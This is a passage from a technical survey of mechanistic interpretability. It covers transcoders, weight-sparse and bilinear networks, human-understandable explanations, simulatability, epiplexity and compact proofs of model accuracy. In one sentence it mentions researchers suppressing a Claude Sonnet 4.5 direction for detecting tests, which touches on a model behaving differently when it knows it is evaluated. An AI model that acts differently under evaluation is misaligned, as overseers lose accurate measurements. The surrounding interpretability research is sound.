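Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph then records what information a head moved from a token but not why the head attended to that token. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct option. It did not explain how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many other cases of this kind.

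They also changed features in the restructured model and made the same changes in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, as expected when errors can grow along a chain. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the earlier feature. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, particularly about nearby effects, but researchers need to check them on the original model. *circuit-tracer*, a public tool, lets other researchers build such graphs and run interventions on any model that has suitable transcoders.

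The cross-layer transcoder falls somewhere between levels 2 and 3. Level 3 requires only that the whole network's output match, but training also pushes the transcoder to match the output of every layer's MLP. It falls short of level 2 because it can compute those outputs from different inputs than the MLPs use. For example, it can rebuild the output of layer 10 partly from features that took their input at layer 2, while the real MLP uses only the activations that reach layer 10.

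### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train new models that should be easier to take apart. They train the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many computations, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

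The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss while fixing every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

These circuits were sufficient for the tasks, since the models could still perform the tasks with everything outside the circuits fixed. They were also necessary, because performance became much worse when the researchers removed only the circuit. Gao and colleagues still consider this kind of ablation an imperfect test, and say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

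They then chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In the first, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in an early MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

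| Task | Size of the circuit described | Connections between its main parts and the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 12 units and 9 connections | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting how deeply lists are nested | 7 units and 4 connections | 283, plus 1,217 for units left out of the description |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels in two heads | 100 |

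The last column roughly indicates how hard it would be to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Gao and colleagues are optimistic about finding the first circuit this way, but not the other two. The description of the list circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, so its figure of seven units makes the mechanism look simpler than it is.

Still, the list circuit provided the best evidence that the explanations are right. According to the explanation, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues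 found that the full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, but the team has found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

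A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights in a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models. This strengthens the case for sparse training but does not make it more efficient.

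### Natural parts and the trace back to the network

Restructuring a network more freely can give more natural parts, but it makes them harder to relate to the original network. An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows both effects. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven consecutive features, all representing Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read.

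However, the longer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other in later layers. The shorter graph can't represent this. If the original model works this way, someone who relied on the shorter graph might remove the Copenhagen features from the first layer and find that later layers partly restored the information.

Researchers cannot use description length to decide how much freedom to allow a restructuring. If no error is permitted, every restructuring that matches the network part by part also matches it as a whole, so dropping the part-by-part requirement either shortens the shortest available description or leaves it unchanged. Comparing methods from different levels by length alone would therefore tend to favour those with the weakest connection to the original network.

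A weight-sparse transformer is unusual because the parts of its circuits are its own neurons and weights. The explanation is closely tied to the sparse model, but isn't guaranteed to apply to any other. Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model so that runs combining layers from both would still give the dense model's outputs.

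They tested this on a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that researchers could look for natural parts in one model and test them in another.

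Researchers can reasonably study a sparse model to find out what kinds of algorithm transformers tend to learn. But to edit a particular model, or rule out a hidden mechanism in it, they need parts they can trace back to that model.

### Networks that researchers can decompose exactly

Transcoders approximate a layer that is hard to decompose. Another option is to build the network from layers that decompose exactly. Many language models use gated linear units, which compute two sets of weighted sums, pass one set through a nonlinear function and multiply the two together. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that a three-dimensional array of weights then describes the layer exactly, so researchers can analyse it from the weights alone. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) developed this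 approach.

If w and v are the two lists of weights for one output, then

y = (w · x)(v · x) = the sum of Bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs i and j,

where Bᵢⱼ = ½(wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ). The table of numbers B is a symmetric matrix, as is the corresponding matrix for any weighted sum of outputs. A standard result in linear algebra allows us to rewrite the formula as

y = λ₁(u₁ · x)² + λ₂(u₂ · x)² + …,

where the directions u are at right angles to one another and each λ gives the strength and sign of a direction's effect. For example, a layer that multiplies two inputs computes

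x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

For inputs of 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. The decomposition is exact for every input, and finding it requires no data.

An exact decomposition may still not be unique or meaningful. The function x₁² + x₂² also equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², so we cannot tell from the weights alone whether the parts are the two inputs or their sum and difference. The method also finds orthogonal directions, but networks often represent concepts along non-orthogonal ones.

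Stacking layers creates another difficulty, because the array grows quickly. With 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the array for one bilinear layer has 768³ entries, or about 453 million. A second such layer multiplies the first layer's products together, so a single array for both would have 768⁵ entries, or about 270 trillion. A tensor network instead stores smaller arrays and records how they connect. Tensor networks suit compositional interpretability well because they already consist of parts and wiring with exact rules for combining them.

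Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues call their models of this kind χ-nets. On their website, CompInterp (2025), they say that the architecture allows mathematical guarantees and the analysis of subcircuits from weights, "without sacrificing performance". They give no model sizes or accuracies there to support the performance claim, and they describe extending the architecture to image networks and transformers as work in progress. In their 2026 paper, Gauderis and colleagues still list tensor networks as a direction for future work, though they call early results encouraging. Neither source includes a demonstration of the approach on a large language model.

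Replacing the MLPs would make only part of a transformer exact in this sense. Standard attention uses exponentials to turn scores into weights, and normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the activations, so neither fits the bilinear formula. TensorLens, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* also covers, includes these steps by writing the whole transformer as a single four-dimensional array. For a text of 100 tokens, each represented by 768 numbers, this array has about 5.9 billion entries. It also changes with every input, so it describes only one run of the model, and it doesn't divide the computation into smaller parts.

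As with weight-sparse transformers, researchers have to choose a bilinear architecture before training, which limits the method. A bilinear layer allows an exact match for each component, the strictest form of level 2, but only in a model built with such layers. For an existing language model, researchers still have to approximate.

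## Whether the parts can be understood by people

A bilinear layer decomposes exactly into directions, but most people would learn nothing from reading one of those directions as a list of 768 numbers. The formal accounts of explanation mostly do not address this problem.

Palumbo and colleagues require an explanation to be a program in a language that people can read. They call both the choice of language and the readability of a given program "domain-specific and subjective", and concentrate on whether the program matches the network. Choosing a language was easy for their 2-SAT network, because clauses and assignments already have names, but it is much harder for a network that writes essays.

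For Gauderis and colleagues, an interpretation assigns terms from a human-interpretable collection, H, to the parts of a model. They do not say which terms qualify. They do require that a reader be able to rebuild each part from its explanation, which excludes vague descriptions such as "a mathematical function" that would be correct for every part but useless. Their formal conditions do not exclude explanations that are too detailed to follow. If H contained matrices of weights, each part could serve as its own explanation, and a reader could rebuild it perfectly.

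Gauderis and colleagues place the remaining difficulty in interpretation complexity, the subjective part of their description length. They say researchers have so far had more success in reducing the other part, the length needed to state the components.

There may be no single H. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do with it. "Responds to atrial fibrillation" explains a feature to a cardiologist, but other readers may need a longer description.

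### The principle of explanatory optimism

A network may use concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest "alien concepts", meaning concepts that affect what the network does but that nobody could ever understand.

The principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory. The weak form holds only that they can understand most of its important behaviour.

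Both forms apply only to intelligences whose implicit knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They have in mind something like the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any mind of a certain kind can understand any other mind of that kind. The definition matters because the principle would be trivially true if the class consisted of the intelligences that people can understand.

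Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without the principle, but they don't argue that the principle is true. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists a similar belief among the field's working assumptions, that networks implement algorithms people can understand at some level of description.

1. Mechanistic interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand.
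2. People cannot understand an explanation that depends on alien concepts.
3. If the weak principle is false, much of a network's important behaviour depends on alien concepts.

The first premise is true of researchers who want to reverse-engineer a network completely, but less clearly true of others. When researchers working with Claude Sonnet 4.5 subtracted the direction associated with detecting tests, they needed to know what the direction did, but not how the whole model worked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that someone who wants to make crude interventions can accept a less precise explanation than someone who wants guarantees.

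The second premise is true by definition, but it is hard to know which concepts are alien and which are only unfamiliar. For example, one network used an unfamiliar Fourier method for modular addition. Once researchers had worked it out, anyone who knew some trigonometry could follow it.

The third premise supports a weaker conclusion than the one Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw. If "most" means more than half, the weak principle would be false for a network if people could understand only 40% of it. An explanation of that 40% could still help someone fix a bug, but it would be of little use for ruling out a hidden mechanism, which might be in the other 60%. Partial explanations could therefore be useful even if the weak principle were false, but complete reverse-engineering needs something close to the strong principle.

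The principle also wouldn't be enough by itself. An understandable explanation might exist without anyone being able to find it.

### Evidence for and against the principle

Some of the best evidence for the principle comes from chess. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned to play at a superhuman level by playing against itself. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI agent and that did not appear in human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied examples of these concepts for a fixed time, and all four performed better than they had at baseline.

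Four grandmasters is a small sample, and the concepts had already been limited to those another program could learn. They may also have learned to find the right moves without being able to state the concept. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that people can't understand a concept just because no person has used it.

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), by contrast, states that the concepts in a vision network's intermediate layers "rarely align naturally" with features that people can interpret, so its method doesn't require a concept to be interpretable. But this is a remark about earlier work, not a new experiment. It is also compatible with the principle, which requires only that people could come to understand the concepts.

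The part of a network that current tools fail to explain is perhaps a bigger worry. In one attribution graph, for example, error nodes hid what had triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal, and nobody could tell whether those nodes stood for alien concepts or for ordinary ones the transcoder had missed.

Readable features are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders can find features that are easier to interpret than neurons, but that these features are not the only way to divide up a model's activity. Researchers designed sparse autoencoders hoping to get readable parts, so the readability of the features may partly reflect that design. An unreadable feature may result from a bad decomposition. The principle is therefore very hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a better decomposition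 would have been readable.

### Whether people can use a description of a part

Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that some plausible explanations turn out to be complete confabulations, which give only an illusion of understanding. Whether an explanation helps readers predict something is a better test than whether they feel they understand it.

A test of a feature's description has to include inputs that don't activate the feature. In earlier studies, researchers often showed people a description next to the inputs that most strongly activated the feature, and asked how well they matched. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall. Suppose a feature responds only to dogs and its description is "animals". All of its top images show animals, so people would approve the description, though it wrongly predicts that the feature will respond to cats. *Beyond Top Activations*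 instead measures the correlation between description and activation over all inputs.

In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from a model that retrieves medical texts. They used a four-point scale to judge whether each feature would activate on a given passage. Half of the 30 passages did activate the feature. The experts' average rating was correct for 27 of the 30. In the other three cases, the feature was active but the experts thought it wasn't, which suggests that some descriptions were too narrow.

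The 95% confidence interval for a score of 27 out of 30 passages runs from about 74% to 97%. The larger limitation is that the researchers drew the features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The result shows that experts can use the best descriptions, but it does not show how many features have good ones.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a test in which three people each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, then picked the text they thought activated the feature. With the best explanation method, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50 (87%), compared with 25 expected from guessing. Because the two texts were so similar, a vague explanation would not have helped much.

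These scores are high for single features, but readers of a compositional explanation have to combine many. If a reader is right about each feature 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, they will be right about all of five features only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). None of these studies asked readers to work out what several parts do together, which is what compositional interpretability is supposed to make possible.

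Time also limits how many features a study can test. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) began with 21 participants and tested only two features from an image model, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, because even two took 25 minutes on average. For each feature, participants looked at five images that strongly activated it, said what they thought it responded to, and predicted how active it would be on parts of other images. The researchers discarded responses in which both explanations were missing or very unspecific, so the results leave out some of the people who understood least.

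One person spending 12.5 minutes on each of the 163,840 features in a single layer's transcoder for Qwen-3 would need about 34,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. Reading finished descriptions would be much quicker, but a model has many layers, and the reader would also have to remember how the features connect.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Simulatability is how well someone with an explanation of a model can predict its outputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". The policy would be bad, but the explanation, if accurate, would be useful because a reader could predict that the model will refuse a question about bath bombs and answer a dangerous request that avoids the word.

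Researchers first measured simulatability with controlled studies of people. These studies are hard to run on a large scale, so researchers have begun to use language models as the readers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model reads the explanation and predicts how the first will answer a related question, such as one about a patient with slightly different symptoms. The explanations helped predict the answers of every model in the study. They also seemed to contain information that an outside observer couldn't have supplied.

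It is not clear how well these results carry over to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies using a model as a stand-in for people by citing earlier evidence that simulatability correlates with people's ratings of how useful an explanation is. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make predictions without using the explanation. If the stand-in and the model being explained can both solve an arithmetic problem, for instance, the stand-in can predict the other model's answer without reading the explanation. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation helps. However, an explanation can also give away the answer. If the task is to predict whether a model called a review negative, the explanation "I was put off by the negative tone" reveals the answer.

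The explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are a model's own accounts of its answers. Even an ideal score would be limited evidence about mechanisms, because the accounts could help predict more answers correctly without matching the model's internal steps.

### Defining interpretability by four symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that existing definitions of interpretability don't tell researchers how to test or design for it. They propose a formal definition in which a model is interpretable to a particular person if it satisfies four symmetries, which are conditions on what must stay the same when someone translates or simplifies the model.

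| Symmetry | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The person can predict the model's outputs | Translating an input into the person's terms and then predicting gives the same answer as running the model and then translating |
| Information invariance | The model keeps only the information that the task needs | A classifier of cats and dogs discards the brightness of single pixels |
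| Concept-closure invariance | The model's concepts apply to the same things as the person's | "Black" can become "noir", which describes the same objects, but not "un" |
| Structural invariance | The model works in a way that the person can reason about | Someone who can reason only with weighted sums needs a linear model |

The last three symmetries deal with problems that the first leaves open. Checking a person's predictions on every input is usually impossible. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, which is far too many to check. (This is fewer than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, although Barbiero and colleagues say it is more.) If ten yes-or-no properties contain everything the task needs, there are only 1,024 cases to check. Concept-closure invariance then limits how one may translate those properties into the person's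 words.

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate structural invariance with XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their example uses probabilities, but the idea is the same without them. A student who thinks in weighted sums might try x₁ + x₂, which is right when at most one input is 1 but gives 2 instead of 0 when both are. No other weighted sum works either. A researcher who can also take the larger of two numbers can correct this by subtracting 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 2 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The same model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

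Barbiero and colleagues say that under these conditions, a decision tree is not interpretable if its questions are about single pixels, because people don't think in pixels. They also rule out sparse autoencoders, on the grounds that the set of functions these can represent has no well-defined structure. In their view, mechanistic interpretability researchers pay too little attention to information invariance and concept-closure invariance, and so end up with too much information and with concepts that don't match human meanings.

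Gauderis and colleagues reply that the symmetries are a natural guide for designing interpretable models but are difficult to apply to a trained black box, because there is no reason to expect such a model to satisfy them. This seems right, since a designer can force a model to use a doctor's concepts, but someone who studies an existing model has to work with whatever concepts training produced. Barbiero and colleagues say one can test how closely a model satisfies each symmetry, which would make the conditions less strict, but they don't give a scale for measuring this.

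Gauderis and colleagues also claim that their framework recovers counterparts of all four symmetries, but this part of their reply is less convincing. They say that minimising interpretation complexity recovers concept-closure invariance, but nobody has a general way to measure it. Structural invariance, they say, is recovered by separating a model's wiring from its functions, but a diagram of XOR with the wiring drawn separately would not help the student.

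Neither side defines what people can understand. Barbiero and colleagues assume that somebody has already specified which kinds of model a person can reason about, and Gauderis and colleagues similarly assume that somebody has specified H.

### Readers with limited computing power

A person also has limited time to work through an explanation, which ordinary description length doesn't account for. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a short program that can turn a random 128-bit seed into a string of a million bits. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every seed, so the string contains only about 128 bits of information beyond the program itself, but it looks like a million random bits to anyone with realistic computing limits.

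Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for observers with such limits. They consider all the programs P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one, P*, that minimises

length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X)).

This is the two-part sum from minimum description length with a time limit added. Epiplexity is the length of P*, which measures the structure the observer can extract. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

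| Data of n bits | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | Very small | Very small |
| Truly random bits | Very small | About n |
| Output of a pseudorandom generator | Very small | About n |

The last row assumes that secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, and that the observer's time is at most polynomial in the length of the data.

An observer with limited computing power sometimes needs a longer model than an unlimited one. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine how cells on a grid switch on and off. An unlimited observer can simulate the rules, but a limited one does better by learning about the objects that emerge, such as the glider, a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Predicting where a lone glider will be after 400 steps takes one division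 (400 ÷ 4 = 100 cells), whereas simulating 400 steps on a 200 × 200 grid takes 16 million cell updates. The rules alone are a shorter description, but the rules plus a note about gliders would be more useful to a person.

This is a problem for any standard that prefers the shortest faithful explanation. Gauderis and colleagues name epiplexity as a possible alternative for future work. Adopting it would require some changes to their proof that compositional description length is an upper bound, because the proof doesn't count the time the reader takes to apply a translation rule. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for observers with a time limit, but only by extending that limit by the time it takes to run the rule. A version of the bound for human readers would therefore probably have to count the time needed to unpack an explanation as well as its length.

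Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, not for judging explanations. They estimate it by training neural networks, for example from the area under a network's loss curve above its final loss, so their estimates reflect what a network can learn with a given amount of computation. A person's memory and concepts differ from a network's. The definition allows other restrictions on the programs, but applying it to people would still require specifying which programs a person can run, which is close to the original problem of specifying H. High epiplexity also means only that there is a lot of structure to learn, which a reader might find either enlightening or overwhelming.

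## Explanations that yield proofs

One can judge an explanation by whether it helps a computer prove something about the network, rather than by whether people can follow it. In the strictest sense, a "formally sound" explanation yields a guarantee that covers every input in a stated domain.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a researcher tests an explanation on n independent random inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

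(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 inputs, the bound is about 1%. The same calculation gives the limit that Palumbo and colleagues reported after 80,000 formulas without a failure.

This bound does not rule out failure on any particular untested input. A network that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so 80,000 tests without a failure are still compatible with about 630 failures on unknown inputs. The bound also assumes that future inputs follow the test distribution, which is false if someone is deliberately looking for failures.

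### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an understanding of a network's mechanism to shorten a proof of a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is at most the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then proves a bound for that network.

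A program that always returns 0 meets this requirement but is useless. A program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but takes far too long for most networks. A good explanation should let us prove a high bound with much less computation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the program may use the explanation as a guide, but the bound it computes must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation therefore leads to a low bound or a long proof rather than a false guarantee.

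### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. Training used less than 2.5% of the possible sequences, so a bound on accuracy over all sequences mostly concerns inputs that were not in the training data.

The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. For example, if a sequence contains 40 and 37, the head gives 40 about 40 times as much attention as 37. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains only such numbers.

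The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences.

The next proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would if repeated. To certify the sequence 17, 42, 9, 30, the program checks simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 17, 42, 17, 30 and 9, 42, 9, 30. Each of these contains at most three different numbers, and there are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose three.

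The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every such choice. They use the fact that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. The program groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. When the second-largest number is too close to the largest for this to work, the program counts the sequence as an error. This rule alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as errors in the model the researchers studied most closely.

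| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% | 2¹² |

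The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about the model's structure. The brute-force proof assumes nothing, so the count is 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰.

The cubic proof is the most impressive of these because it takes about four million times less computation than brute force, yet the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage grows with sequence length. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%.

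### Proof length, tightness and understanding

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which suggests that they rely on a better understanding of the mechanism. The shorter proofs also gave looser bounds.

More understanding goes with worse bounds because the proofs use that understanding to simplify the model, and every simplification discards something. Among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful simplification gave a tighter bound. For instance, some proofs treat the table of attention scores as though it varied in only one direction. The closer this was to the truth for a particular model, the higher the proven accuracy tended to be. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the accuracy of this approximation accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. That is reasonable evidence that tightness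 reflects faithfulness, but a loose bound could have other causes.

### Why small errors weaken a bound

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into a simple main part and a remainder that looks like noise. They can calculate the effect of the main parts with little compute, but they also have to bound the effect of the remainders. In the model they studied most closely, multiplying out the remainders shows that the remainders can change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Methods that use less compute give much higher bounds.

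| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and inspect the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each can stretch a vector, then multiply these four factors | 43 |
| Use the square root of the sum of squared entries for each, then multiply | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 7. The real error therefore has the same effect as changing a number by about a quarter, but with a limit of 43, the proof has to allow for a change of six. With a limit of 2,732, it can't even assume that 63 gets more attention than 0.

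All four limits are correct. The higher ones allow for each remainder amplifying the previous one's error as much as it can. The trained model's remainders don't amplify errors this much, but the researchers know of no proof of this that is much shorter than multiplying the remainders out. A more specialised method reduces the limit to 5.67 but still requires some of the multiplication. The version that avoids multiplication gives a limit of 97, which helps explain why proven accuracy falls from 67.5% to 31.6% in the last row of the earlier table.

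Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why noise fails to build up in a network. They suggest future work could replace worst-case limits with estimates of typical errors. This might produce more useful numbers for large models, but those numbers would no longer be guaranteed to hold for every input.

### Proofs as a test of rival explanations

The modular-addition network is a natural next case because it has an MLP. Nanda and colleagues had described what the MLP produces, but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the MLP carries out numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces, and supports this explanation with a formal proof.

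Wu and colleagues used proofs to help settle the dispute between Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues. One version of the task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both groups had missed, and proposed an explanation that partly unifies the two accounts.

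Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. For each input, it finds how far the right answer leads in the idealised version and how much the real network could differ. If the right answer leads by 5 and the difference can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45% of the trained models, with a program that ran three times faster than brute force. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. This favours the new explanation, but they wrote the programs themselves, and someone else might have found a better way to turn the earlier explanations into proofs. For the other 55%, a low bound could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the proof's bound is too loose.

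### Finding circuits with a verifier

In these studies, researchers first explained a model and then wrote a proof by hand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses a neural network verifier to find circuits automatically. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces such an output.

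They prove two properties, each with a tolerance δ:

- **Input robustness.** For every image z in which each pixel is within ε of its value in one of the given images, |circuit's score for z − network's score for z| ≤ δ. Everything outside the circuit stays at zero.
- **Patching robustness.** The same limit holds on the given images themselves when everything outside the circuit takes any activations that the network could produce on some image in a chosen region.

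In the main experiments on classifiers, the score is that of the correct class. To check a circuit, Hadad and colleagues join it to the full network, giving the verifier one larger network, and require their outputs to differ by at most δ. The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, removing it only if the verifier can prove that the limit still holds.

They compare this with an ordinary search that checks the limit only on the given images. The table shows the results for input robustness.

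| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, ordinary and proven | Ordinary circuits that are robust | Time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6, 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5, 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9, 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8, 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

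The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and the largest of the four networks has roughly 270,000, judging by its layers. The paper gives the digit network's total as 31 neurons, but its layers have 13, 11 and 10, which add up to 34. All the proven circuits are robust because the search accepted only robust ones.

The comparison puts the ordinary search at a disadvantage, since it used only three images for each circuit. Its low scores show that three tests are weak evidence about nearby images. A search with thousands of slightly altered images might do better, but it still could not prove anything about the images it left out.

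The verifier can also show when a small circuit is not enough. When ε was raised from 0.01 to 0.05 for the digits, the average proven circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For the everyday objects, patching robustness required 65.6 of the 72 filters on average. A circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little, even though its guarantee is strong.

A search that removes one component at a time can also stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the answer is x₂. Removing any one component changes the answer, but removing both copies of x₁ doesn't. The first component alone is therefore a complete circuit, but a search that starts with all three would never find it.

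This happens because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if three conditions hold. A circuit must have both kinds of robustness to count as faithful, the patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region must be one that the network could produce. The simple search then finds a circuit that becomes unfaithful if any set of components is removed. The third condition is hard to meet because activations in one layer usually restrict those in the next.

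### Whether guarantees should be the goal

Some of the claims people most want to make about a network cover every input. Someone who edits a model to remove a dangerous behaviour wants to know that the behaviour cannot return and that the edit hasn't damaged anything else. Testing can find a counterexample, but it can't establish that none exists. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of only 20 tokens, so it is more realistic to seek such guarantees for a limited domain, such as one component or a restricted set of prompts.

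Proofs would also give the field a common way to grade explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compact proofs can evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. Researchers could then compare explanations by the bounds they yield and the work needed to prove those bounds.

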